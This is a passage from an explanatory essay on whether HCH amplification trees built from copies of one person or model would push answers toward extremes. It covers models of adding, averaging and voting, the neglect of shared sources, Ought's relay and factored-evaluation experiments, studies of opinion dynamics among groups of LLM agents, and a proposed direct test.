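| Messages between copies | Connections between different topics | Mutual encouragement, and pressure on a dissenter |
| Shared memory | Knowledge that builds up over time | A visible majority view, and repeated arguments that seem independent |

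How often these problems occurred would depend on what Hugh asked. He could encourage a copy to look for weaknesses by asking "What would change your mind?", whereas asking "So you still think it's a good idea?" would encourage the copy to restate his view, which tends to strengthen it with enough repetition. Copies who wrote directly to one another would be more like an ordinary discussion group, although they would still have only Hugh's memories to draw on.

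Time budgets would also offer less protection. If Hugh can return to the same copy as often as he likes, that copy may think for many hours in total, even if each reply takes only 15 minutes. Hugh could then hold one long conversation with that copy instead of dividing the question.

Errors could also spread further if nodes shared a memory. If the root and every node in the two levels below it ask three subquestions each, the tree has 40 nodes. In weak HCH, a mistaken answer from a bottom node can reach only the three nodes on its path to the root, unless one of them repeats it in a later subquestion. If a copy in strong HCH writes the same mistake into the shared memory, all 39 others could read it. They could also correct it, but only if at least one had reason to doubt it.

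An experiment with real workers might not reproduce these effects. Ought points out that nobody can save a person's mental state and return to it later, so a different worker would have to answer follow-up questions from the first worker's notes. The new worker would have no earlier statement of his own to defend, but he also wouldn't know about any doubts left out of the notes, which Hugh would most want to ask about.

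Ought describes two other additions that could recover some information without a conversation. In one, answers can be revised, so if a worker later corrects the reply about parking, the system marks the question above it for review. In the other, a node can inspect the record of the whole tree, so Hugh could discover that two replies used the same newspaper article. Ought warns that reasoning about a large tree would be difficult when each person sees only a small part at a time. Hugh might also look mainly at the parts he already doubts.

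The record could also include the questions above a node. A copy who looked them up could fill in what a loaded subquestion left out, but he could also slant his reply.

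## Does depth in a tree act like repeated rounds of discussion?

A like-minded group that meets every month can move further toward an extreme than one that meets once. Sunstein calls such meetings "iterated polarization games", and expects extreme movements when members meet regularly and seldom hear competing views. A copy of Hugh ends once he has answered, so he never takes part in a second round. But another copy uses his answer when answering a third, so small shifts at each level could add up on the way to the root, much as they would over a series of meetings.

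Whether depth acts like repeated rounds of discussion depends mostly on how each copy uses the answers he reads. He could add them to his own view, average them, combine them as evidence or count them as votes. The three small models below illustrate the arithmetic, but their numbers don't describe any real tree.

The models also make the large simplifying assumption that every copy receives the same question. In HCH, questions usually get smaller further down the tree, and a copy who compares what walkers and drivers spend returns an answer that his asker can't combine with a rating of the closure. The models fit best when Hugh asks other copies what they think of the whole question, or of one nearly as broad.

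### Adding and averaging

Suppose Hugh's unaided rating of the Mill Street closure is a = +1. A copy at the bottom of the tree consults nobody and returns +1. Each copy above him asks one other copy for a rating, and adds a share g of the reply to his own view. If xₖ is the rating from a copy with k levels below him, then

xₖ = a + g × xₖ₋₁, with x₀ = a.

The table compares two values of g with a Hugh who averages his own view and the reply.

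| Levels below | Adds half the reply (g = 0.5) | Adds nine tenths (g = 0.9) | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1.50 | +1.90 | +1 |
| 2 | +1.75 | +2.71 | +1 |
| 4 | +1.94 | +4.10 | +1 |
| 6 | +1.98 | +5.22 | +1 |

With g = 0.5, the rating approaches +2, and extra depth makes almost no difference after three or four levels. With g = 0.9, it passes +5, the end of the scale, at the sixth level. In general, the rating approaches a / (1 − g), so a Hugh who starts at +1 passes +5 only if g is above 0.8. No experiment seems to have measured g for a person reading his own earlier answers.

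The rating climbs because Hugh counts the same lean many times. The reply he reads already includes his own +1, and he adds part of that reply to his +1 again. If he first subtracted his own view from the reply and added only the difference, he would stay at +1 however deep the tree was.

Averaging has the same effect without any subtraction, since the average of +1 and +1 is +1. The standard mathematical models of how opinions spread work this way. In each round of the DeGroot model, everyone moves a fixed part of the way towards the average opinion of the people they listen to. Friedkin and Johnsen added a pull back towards each person's original opinion. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) describes both models and the limit they share, which is that no opinion can leave the group's starting range as long as each new opinion is a weighted average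 of earlier ones. Some groups of language models do leave it. Under these models, three neighbours at +1, +2 and +3 might all settle on +3, but never on +4. If every copy of Hugh starts at +1, the range is a single point and no copy's opinion can change.

Opinions can still shift within the range. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose that stubborn extremists explain the shift more simply than the usual psychological accounts do. If the neighbour at +3 refuses to move and the other two keep moving towards him, the average rises from +2 to +3, even though opinions change only by averaging. Copies of Hugh are all equally stubborn, and those at the same level never hear one another. The nearest equivalent in a tree is a Hugh who gives more weight to firm replies. In the nine-argument example, weighting each copy's rating by its strength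 would raise the average from +1 to about +1.6.

People seem to combine judgments more by averaging than by adding, at least with bare numbers. According to *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, the finding that human judgment often follows an averaging rule is among the best supported in research on judgment. Depth should therefore do little to make answers more extreme in a tree that passes up only ratings. When copies return reasons, some adding is more likely, because Hinsz and Davis found that the number of arguments matters.

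### One article, counted twenty-five times

Confidence in a fact is different, because independent evidence should accumulate. Suppose the question is whether the closure would raise takings, and Hugh would give even odds if he knew nothing about it. He remembers one newspaper article, which justifies 60% confidence, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The root asks five copies, and each of them asks five more. All 25 copies at the bottom remember the same article and report 60%.

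A copy in the middle reads five reports of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If he treats them as independent, he multiplies their odds together and gets 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is 88%. The root then reads five reports of 88% and does the same. His odds are 1.5²⁵, about 25,000 to 1, so he is over 99.99% sure. The right answer is still 60%, because the tree contains only one article.

The same multiplication would have been correct if the 25 copies had held 25 separate pieces of evidence. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) show that rational people who pool independent information should usually end up more extreme than they began. In their example, three people estimate a quantity that is usually close to zero. Each has one noisy signal, and the signals are 0, 1 and 2. One signal is weak evidence, so each person's estimate is only a fifth of their signal, giving 0, 0.2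 and 0.4. Once they share their signals, they have three times as much evidence and can trust it more, so the correct estimate becomes 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their individual estimates.

Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, reach a similar conclusion. They assume that a group wants the same things as its members but has better information, and give conditions under which the group's best choices vary more than its members' do. Sobel's earlier working paper, *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (2006), found that unless what people know is restricted, their separate recommendations place no limit on what the group should decide. In the example of the furniture shop's car park, two copies might each recommend the closure even though the facts they hold would together be a decisive reason against it.

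Copies of Hugh meet the assumption about shared aims better than any committee could. But the assumption about better information is doubtful, because the 25 copies with the newspaper article all thought of the same thing.

Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that rational pooling explains the shifts in human groups either. People in Boulder and Colorado Springs had followed public arguments about affirmative action and same-sex unions for years and had little new to tell one another, but their views still shifted. Glaeser and Sunstein suggest that people are "Credulous Bayesians", who update sensibly except that they treat what others tell them as more independent and less biased than it is.

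In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, the noise in each person's signal has a shared part and an individual part, and a credulous person underestimates the shared part. Copies who all rely on one memory are the extreme case, in which all the noise is shared. The table applies the model's formulas to that case, with the values from Glaeser and Sunstein's example. Every copy has the signal 1, and Hugh wrongly treats the copies as fully independent. The last two columns give the average squared error.

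| Copies whose signals Hugh reads | His estimate | Error he expects | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

The right estimate is 0.20 in every row. If Hugh ignored all the evidence and answered zero, his average squared error would be 0.25, so reading three copies credulously is already worse than reading none. The credulous Hugh also becomes more confident as he becomes less accurate. Glaeser and Sunstein prove that error grows with group size only when people are credulous enough and share enough of their noise. When people allow for most of the overlap, larger groups do better.

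### What people do with a shared source

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for a shared source when they know exactly how it is shared. Their 188 participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, produced equally reliable estimates. Half of the participants saw all four estimates. The other half saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others.

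In one task the true number was 10,000, and the computers estimated 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708, which average 7,232. Participants with the mixed numbers saw 2,543, 6,662, 4,721 and 5,626. They could recover the originals with simple arithmetic and reach the same 7,232, but averaging the mixed numbers directly gave 4,888. The median answer was 7,232 among those who saw the originals and 6,200 among those who saw the mixed numbers. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups differed significantly in the direction that correlation neglect predicts.

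This is good evidence that people overlook shared sources, but weaker evidence for the climb from 60% to 99.99%, because the participants who overlooked the source mostly averaged the numbers they saw. Averaging five reports of 60% gives 60%, which happens to be right.

The error these participants made would affect a tree more mildly. By averaging the mixed numbers, they gave computer A 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Suppose Hugh's newspaper article supports a rating of +4 for the closure, and three other memories each support +1. Weighting all four equally gives +1.75. If three copies each average the article with a different one of the other memories, and a fourth returns the article alone, a Hugh who averages their replies reaches about +2.9. That is a large shift, but it can't take the rating past the article's +4. The rating also moves toward whichever memory the copies share,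 so a well-remembered article against the closure would pull him the other way.

Hugh would reach 88% only if he overlooked the common source and also treated agreement as something that accumulates. The other well-supported finding in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* is that when people should combine evidence by Bayes' rule, they usually change their estimates less than the rule requires. But in the experiments by Robert Baron and colleagues, people became more extreme merely on learning that others agreed, which suggests that agreement does accumulate to some degree. The 99.99% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the error than as a forecast.

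### Votes that become firmer without changing a mind

Hugh could also combine answers by counting them. Suppose the question is simply whether to close Mill Street, and that he says yes in 60% of independent runs, depending on what comes to mind. A copy who asks five others and returns the majority's answer says yes with probability

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.683.

If the root goes with the majority of five such copies, he says yes 81% of the time. A third level raises this to 95%, and a fourth to 99.9%.

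Nobody's opinion of the closure has changed, since the copies who vote lean exactly as Hugh does alone. But if a researcher scored yes as +1 and no as −1 and averaged over many runs, the unaided Hugh would score 0.20 and the two-level tree 0.63. D would be 0.43, entirely because of the voting rule.

Psychologists call a rule that turns members' views into a group decision a social decision scheme. Sunstein cites a 1992 article by Johannes Zuber and colleagues, on arguments and social decision schemes, as an example of work that distinguishes the movement of groups (choice shift) from the movement of individuals (group polarization). Voting in a tree can produce choice shift without group polarization. A researcher couldn't detect this from the root's single answer, but one who kept the separate votes could see that they were no more favourable than Hugh's unaided answers.

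In this example, the extra level doesn't make the root more likely to say yes. If he asked all 25 copies directly and took one vote, he would say yes 85% of the time, slightly more often than with two levels. The extra level's only benefit is that he doesn't have to read 25 replies.

The effect also depends on restricting answers to yes or no. On a rating scale, the median answer of five copies is more stable than one copy's answer but usually no more extreme. In the nine-argument example, the median would be +1 in 83% of cases, compared with 54% for a single copy's answer. Voting has no effect if Hugh's machine always gives the same answer to the same question, because every copy votes the same way.

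Majority voting strengthens whichever answer is more common, right or wrong. The conjunction error is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Glaeser and Sunstein mention a finding that groups make this error more often than individuals when most individuals make it, and less often when few do. Majority voting alone would produce that pattern. On a question that Hugh gets wrong in 60% of runs, his two-level tree would get it wrong in 81%.

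### An echo chamber without bias

In *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, the philosopher Steven Hales (2025) uses the same arithmetic to explain how reasonable people in a group could all become certain. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads wins the best of five tosses 68% of the time. In his account, a group likewise ends up more confident than its average member. Members trust the group, so they become more confident when they learn how confident it is. Combining their new confidence levels makes the group more confident still, and this repeats until everyone is certain. Hales argues that each step follows a reasonable principle, so an echo chamber can form without biased or careless members.

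The argument is weakest where it moves from the vote to the group's confidence. The 68% is the chance that a vote comes out yes. It would also be a reason for 68% confidence that yes is correct if the votes were independent evidence and the voters were right more often than not. Hales deliberately assumes neither condition, because he wants to explain how groups become certain, whether or not they are right. But a Hugh who knows that he says yes in 60% of runs learns from the vote only how he tends to answer.

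Hales considers the objection that members of an echo chamber become surer without new evidence, and gives three replies. One compares the members to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act reasonably and still reach a bad result. That may be a fair account of how members become surer, but it doesn't make their final confidence accurate.

He also borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that when many people accept a claim from one source, their agreement adds some support, because each has checked the claim against their own background beliefs and vouches for it. This argument is much weaker in a tree, because the copies have the same background beliefs, so if Hugh is too ready to believe a certain newspaper, every copy is too.

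The remaining reply relies on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people have the same prior beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Two copies of Hugh fit the first condition better than any two different people could. But the theorem implies only that their estimates will match, not that they should become more confident. Copies who all say 60% because of the same article already agree, so the theorem gives them no reason to move to 61%.

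A tree also lacks part of Hales's cycle. Members of an echo chamber bring the confidence they gained at one meeting to the next. A fresh copy of Hugh starts from his original view, and the increase reaches him only through the replies. If the copies at one level refused to count agreement as evidence and relied only on their own memories, they would return 60% and cancel the increase that had built up below them. To do the same, members of a human group would have to give up confidence they already felt.

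### Would a careful Hugh avoid the error?

Because Hugh knows that every reply comes from a copy of himself, he can predict each one before reading it by asking what he would have answered. If he expects a copy to say 60% and it does, he has learned almost nothing and should not change his estimate. If every copy follows this rule, the tree with the newspaper article returns 60% at any depth.

The rule is a simple case of what the economists Eyster and Rabin call "anti-imitation". Enke and Zimmermann explain that a rational person often has to subtract what he has already counted from what others tell him. Their Bonn experiments give some idea of whether people manage this. They scored each participant from 0 (allowed fully for the shared source) to 1 (ignored it completely). The table gives the median scores from their appendix.

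| Version of the task | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four messages from four computers | 0.68 |
| The same, with three times the reward | 0.65 |
| Four messages from two computers | 0.25 |
| Two messages from two computers | 0.00 |

The larger reward made participants spend longer on the task but didn't improve their answers. In another version, participants switched between tasks with shared and separate sources, and the instructions told them to pay special attention to which kind they faced. This reduced average neglect by 0.25 points, from about 0.54. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediate computers did had a similar effect. Most participants could evidently do the arithmetic once they noticed they needed to.

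These results support the careful-Hugh defence, because the instructions at every node could begin by reminding Hugh that all the replies come from people with his memories. The results also suggest having each node read few replies, since neglect disappeared with two messages. But in that version one of the two messages was the right answer, so participants could succeed without calculating anything. A tree whose nodes read only two replies also needs more levels to consult the same number of copies, which gives any remaining error more chances to compound.

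Knowing about the overlap isn't enough. The Bonn participants knew about it from a detailed explanation with a diagram, and could begin only after correctly calculating some of the mixed numbers themselves. Enke and Zimmermann also expect reminders to be specific to a context, so a Hugh alert to repeated newspaper articles might still miss that three copies had all thought of his mother's shopping trips.

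They also found that most participants either corrected for the shared source almost completely or hardly corrected at all. This matters more for a tree than for an ordinary group. A discussion group would probably contain both kinds of people, and a careful member could point out that everyone had read the same article. A tree has Hugh at every level, so either every level corrects for the overlap and the error never starts, or every level repeats it.

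The division may be less sharp than this suggests. In two other versions of the four-message task, the medians were only 0.24 and 0.39, and the same person's answers varied from task to task. It would still be sensible to test a candidate on such problems before building a tree from copies of him. Participants with better school grades and higher intelligence test scores were less prone to the error, but testing the candidate on the problems directly would be more informative than either measure.

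### Could he tell how much his copies overlap?

The participants in Bonn could work out exactly what their messages had in common, but Hugh usually can't. A copy that replies "Walkers, I think" doesn't mention the article behind its answer, and another copy may have given the same reply for a different reason. Hugh has to guess how many independent reports his five replies amount to.

We call his guess w. In the newspaper example the right value is 1, and a Hugh who completely overlooks the overlap uses 5. The table shows how sure the root becomes if every copy uses the same w and every report at the bottom is 60%.

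| Value of w | 1 level | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 61% | 62% | 66% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 62% | 64% | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 88% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A Hugh who counts five replies as 1.2 reports has corrected for nearly all of the repetition. His remaining error is too small to notice at one level, but over ten levels it produces 92% confidence. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022) find a similar effect in a model of friends who pass on news. The agents know that some friends share selectively, and they update by Bayes' rule. If the information is poor enough, their beliefs can still move apart when they misjudge the selection even slightly.

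Hugh can become overconfident by repeating a discount that is correct for a single level. By the formula from the Dutch casino data, five guesses from one person are worth about 1.36 guesses from different people, and 25 are worth only about 1.47, because they all share that person's bias. If Hugh knew the figure for five copies, he might reasonably use it at every level. After five levels he would be 87% sure, although by the same formula even an unlimited number of copies could justify only about 65%. To discount correctly, he would need to know how many levels were below him, which he can't learn from a returned answer.

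Hugh could protect himself by treating all agreement as repetition, but he would then also discard new evidence. When copies recall different pieces of evidence, as in the nine-argument example, their combined evidence can justify a probability of 77% where a single copy would say 60%. If he ignored every reply that agreed with him, he would stay at 60%.

It is safer to ask for reasons and count each reason once, however many copies give it. The newspaper article then counts once whether five copies mention it or 25, and depth stops mattering. Hugh can see the overlap instead of having to estimate it. This works only if each copy passes on the reasons he received as well as his own, and the reply has room for them.

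When replies give only a confidence level, Hugh should be suspicious of a high one. If Hugh would say 60% and a copy with his memories reports 88%, the copy has either remembered something important or counted other copies' agreement as evidence. Hugh can send a new copy to find out which. If the new copy can't name a fact that Hugh overlooked, he should go back to 60%.

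## What do experiments with divided work and language-model groups show?

A further search found no direct test of polarization in an HCH tree, but some experiments come close. In Ought's experiments, people worked on small parts of a task without knowing the whole, much as HCH nodes do, but the researchers measured whether the results were correct, not whether anyone's opinion had shifted. In other experiments, several instances of one language model discuss an issue while researchers track their opinions. These instances resemble copies of a person more than any human group does, but they all discuss the same question instead of delegating parts of it.

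### A puzzle passed along a chain

Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Goldhaber and Evans describe the experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the puzzle. The relay ended when a player found the correct answer. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

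The volunteer players worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 puzzles and solved four. This result is only weak evidence that the method fails, because the players were spread thinly across the puzzles and only 25 puzzles passed through more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

In the longest relay, a mistake in a single line of code remained until the last of 41 players. Players had difficulty finding it in ten minutes because the problem was so large and complex. Similarly, a fresh copy of Hugh in HCH gains little from being free to reject a doubtful reply if he has no time to check it.

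One player recalled that reading the earlier notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. He made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole puzzle. This supports the idea behind HCH that a person can do useful work on a narrow question without knowing its context. But the relay was a chain in which players could read everything earlier players had left, which people in an HCH tree can't do.

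### An argument judged one step at a time

Ought's later experiment was closer to a tree. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw a small part of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and backed those with short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

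Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and rated how likely it was to be true, given the evidence they were shown. The group rejected the main claim if even one step failed. This rule is stricter than the one Hugh uses when he reads three yeses and concludes that the closure will succeed.

The researchers analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim classified 55% of claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw quotations, and to 69% when the argument included smaller claims. The researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other rules lowered the 69% figure to as little as 55%. They don't claim that adding the smaller claims made a real difference.

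Their examples show how evidence can mislead a judge who lacks context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem plausible. The review also mentioned that one of them had graduated from college, but its evidence about their ages was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Under one of the rules, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they overlooked that important evidence was missing.

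Judges also tended to accept the steps they saw, and their average rating was above 50% for most steps, even those that the experts considered false. This suggests that whoever selects the evidence has an advantage, even when an opponent can reply. But the judges may also have tended to answer yes in general, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An HCH tree has no opponent unless Hugh asks a copy to act as one.

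None of this shows whether dividing the work strengthens an initial leaning, because the judges didn't have one. Without evidence, their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims.

Ought had a different goal, which *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* describes as learning whether amplification and related approaches are viable. *Epistemology of HCH* explains that such experiments test how much a real approximation of HCH can do, on the assumption that HCH itself has the right aims. Correctly solving a puzzle or judging a claim about a film shows competence, not a change of view.

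Early work with language models had the same focus. EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with calculations nested inside one another. When the model worked in steps, its accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 17% with three. When it answered directly, its accuracy was lower at every depth, falling from 15% to 2%. Dividing the work helped, but errors still accumulated. This is evidence that depth makes answers less reliable, but not that it makes them more one-sided, because an incorrect sum isn't an extreme opinion.

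### When one model talks to itself

Instances of a language model are separate runs of the same program. They share everything the model learned in training, much as copies of Hugh share his memories. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far, and the randomness in choosing each word.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, a September 2026 study, includes a simulation based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four agents started with ratings of 0, +1, +2 and +3 on a scale from −3 to +3, and discussed a question until they agreed. Their average starting rating was +1.5, so based on the human results, we would expect a move towards +3.

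The researchers first tried three spreads of starting ratings, with 12 discussions for each, and none produced polarization. With the widest spread, which they kept for the main study, the agents' consensus moved 0.58 points towards the centre. In 24 later discussions with more varied wording, the average rating changed by only −0.09 points, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

If the 24 discussions were independent, their variation suggests that the true average shift was between about −0.33 and +0.15. In Sunstein's example about nuclear power, a group moved one point on a scale ten points wide, which would be 0.6 points on the simulation's shorter scale. The simulation therefore gives some evidence against a shift of that size, at least for the three models it used.

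More discussion didn't produce more extreme views either. When the researchers told each agent that it would rather say what it thought than take a middle position, the agents talked two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed about the same.

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, compared six models. In each run, ten agents built from one model discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds, starting from different views. After every round, each agent answered a questionnaire that scored its view from −1 to +1. In a control condition, agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly without hearing from one another. The table shows, for four of the models, the standard deviation of the agents' views, which started at 0.47 and is higher when the agents are further apart.

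| Model | After discussion | After questionnaires alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | about 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | about 0.28 |

Agents built from Claude Opus 5 ended close together after discussion, but they also did so in the control without discussion, so their agreement isn't evidence of social influence. Agents built from GPT-4.1 drifted apart in the control, and discussion seems to have prevented this. Researchers studying a tree could similarly attribute a change to the tree when Hugh would have changed the same way by himself.

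These figures measure the distance between agents, not whether a group's average became more extreme. Some averages did. When the researchers gave agents firmer personas on opposite sides, GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved from +0.67 to +0.91. When agents also had group labels and heard more from their own side, GPT-4.1's overall spread rose from 0.47 to 0.58. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this polarization, but the final spread is no larger than the one GPT-4.1 reached through questionnaires alone. The labels may only have stopped discussion from bringing the agents together.

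No population polarized from a neutral start, and the researchers conclude that discussion can maintain or amplify divisions among such agents but didn't create them. However, *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which networks of agents formed echo chambers and polarized much as people do, and one in which they converged. Results depend on the model and on which agents hear from each other.

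### Views that leave their starting range

In June 2026, Pokharel and Dantu published the study mentioned earlier, in which some groups of models moved beyond all their members' starting views. In each run, three instances of one model tried to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Pokharel and Dantu arranged the instances in a ring, so each received its own last answer and one neighbour's before revising. They ran ten cases three times with each of three models, for a total of 90 runs of five rounds each.

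In some runs, the probability that the instances gave to the correct disease rose above the highest figure any of them had started with. Averaging can't produce this. Pokharel and Dantu explain it by giving each instance a hidden "anchor", b, a view that it tends to return to whatever its neighbour says. In each round,

new view = old view − α × (old view − neighbour's view) − β × (old view − b),

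where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β the strength of the anchor's.

Suppose three copies of Hugh behaved this way, each starting at +2 on the Mill Street closure with an anchor at +4. The copies all agree, so the α term is zero. With β at 0.34, roughly what the researchers estimated for all three models, the ratings after each round would be +2.68, +3.13, +3.43, +3.62 and +3.75. The group would appear to have polarized, but each copy would have reached the same rating by reconsidering alone, so the movement comes from thinking longer and not from the tree's structure.

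The evidence for anchors is good only for Llama. When the researchers predicted changes in runs they hadn't used to fit the equation, anchors accounted for 44% of the variation in Llama's views, compared with about 5% for ordinary averaging. Anchors gave no better predictions on average for Qwen and much worse ones for gpt-oss. Llama's anchors also lay much further from its starting views, which would explain why it left its starting range more. The result isn't evidence of error, because rising confidence in the correct disease is an improvement.

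### Agreement with fewer facts

Ratings alone can't show whether a group still has good reasons for its view, so Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They broke 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news topics into short factual statements and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then exchanged messages for three rounds, either with the whole group, along the branches of a tree, or along a chain.

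The table shows how many of the important facts about the news topics still appeared anywhere in the group's final messages.

| Model | Everyone hears everyone | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

At worst, agents lost about 72% of the important facts during discussion. The choice of model affected the loss far more than the layout did. Most of the loss came from the exchange between agents, since GPT-4.1 agents lost only 19.2% of these facts over three rounds without hearing from one another. The surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones.

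The agents also moved towards the same position. Telling them to be stubborn preserved much more disagreement but hardly any more facts, so agreement and loss of facts don't always go together. Losing facts could also affect the verdict. On ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, the group gave the wrong verdict 19.2% of the time.

One of these layouts shares only the name "tree" with HCH. Its tree describes which agents heard which others, and all the agents discussed the same issue for several rounds. The agents also started with different facts, whereas a new copy of Hugh could recall a fact that an earlier copy left out. The results are more relevant to conclusions that a copy works out, because the next copy won't have them unless they are in the reply.

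In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss 40 short news cases under several sets of rules, including the Delphi method. Repeatedly pooling messages made agents agree more but narrowed the range of information. When agents instead passed ideas on in a relay, they kept a wider range but had less of it in common. An HCH tree seems to combine the two, since copies at the same level write separately and the Hugh above them pools their answers. If the pattern carries over, the range would narrow each time he pools answers, though he could keep it wider by asking for more detail.

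### How the results fit together

Some groups of models move towards the middle, while others go beyond everyone's starting view. One explanation that fits much of the evidence is that discussion gives the model opportunities to return to its own view. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the agents' starting views, and the model's own view may have been different. The group appears to moderate if the model's own view lies nearer the middle than the assigned ones, and to move to an extreme if it lies outside their range.

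Wan and colleagues' results support this. The majority position after discussion matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and layout, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. Of the six models that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues studied, three were best described by a pull towards each agent's starting view, and only one by a common point that attracted all the agents.

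If the explanation is right, experiments with assigned opinions are weaker evidence about HCH than they seem. Hugh's copies all start from Hugh's own view, so the only natural position for them to return to is the one they already hold or would reach through longer thought. A return to the model's own view could also hide a small polarizing effect. The lack of polarization in these discussions is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out polarization in a tree whose copies start with a real leaning. The discussions also don't test the choice of subquestions, which seems the most likely source of a shift in a tree.

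### Can models stand in for people?

Language models are poor predictors of how often people agree. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human groups that had worked on another of Wason's puzzles, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion.

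About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which makes the groups hard to compare. Shao therefore looked separately at the 45 groups in which everyone had posted. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of the human groups, compared with 85.2% of the groups of agents in a model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% of those in its reasoning mode.

Agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy in Shao's experiment. When he replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode were unanimous, and 74.0% of all groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

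In another of Shao's comparisons, agents couldn't see one another's messages. Although the members of each group started from different answers, they all reached the same one in 91% of groups in reasoning mode and 31% of groups in chat mode. Near-copies can therefore agree almost completely without influencing one another.

Models also seem to respond to messages differently from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired 391 people with simulated counterparts who read the same three comments on topics such as a universal basic income. The models struggled to reproduce the people's changes of view. In a separate simulation in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms*, agents could punish one another for contributing too little to a shared project. Human groups with this power keep contributing, but the share of decisions in which agents contributed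 fell from 88.6% in the first three periods to 79.2% in the last three.

These differences matter less for a system that someone might build. HCHᴾ and iterated amplification use a model to imitate a person, so a model's tendency to agree with itself too readily would be a weakness of the system as well as a flaw in the experiment. Experiments with models can therefore provide direct evidence about trees made of those models, but only indirect evidence about the ideal HCH.

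### A direct test

A direct test would start from views that the model or person already holds. As described earlier, researchers would collect repeated unaided answers to establish u, use separate unaided answers to select questions with a clear lean, and include some questions with known answers. They would also reverse half the questions, for example by asking whether to keep Mill Street open to cars, in case the subject tends to say yes to anything.

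They would then obtain answers to the same questions in five ways:

- **Unaided.** One instance answers within a node's normal budget.
- **Unaided with more time.** One instance thinks for as long as the whole tree does in total.
- **Independent votes.** Thirteen instances answer separately, and the researchers record both the majority and the average rating.
- **Discussion.** Thirteen instances read one another's messages and give their ratings privately afterwards.
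- **Tree.** Thirteen nodes divide the question, and only the root gives a final rating.

Using 13 copies lets researchers change a tree's depth without changing its size. The root can consult 12 nodes directly, three nodes that each consult three more, or a chain of 12. The number of copies could then no longer explain the result, but depth would still not be the only difference, because a node that reads 12 replies has a harder task than one that reads three.

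Researchers would also vary the subquestions. The root could write its own, use neutral ones prepared in advance, or use a list from someone who leans the opposite way from the root. Finally, they would vary whether nodes return only a verdict, add a confidence level, or add a confidence level, reasons and sources.

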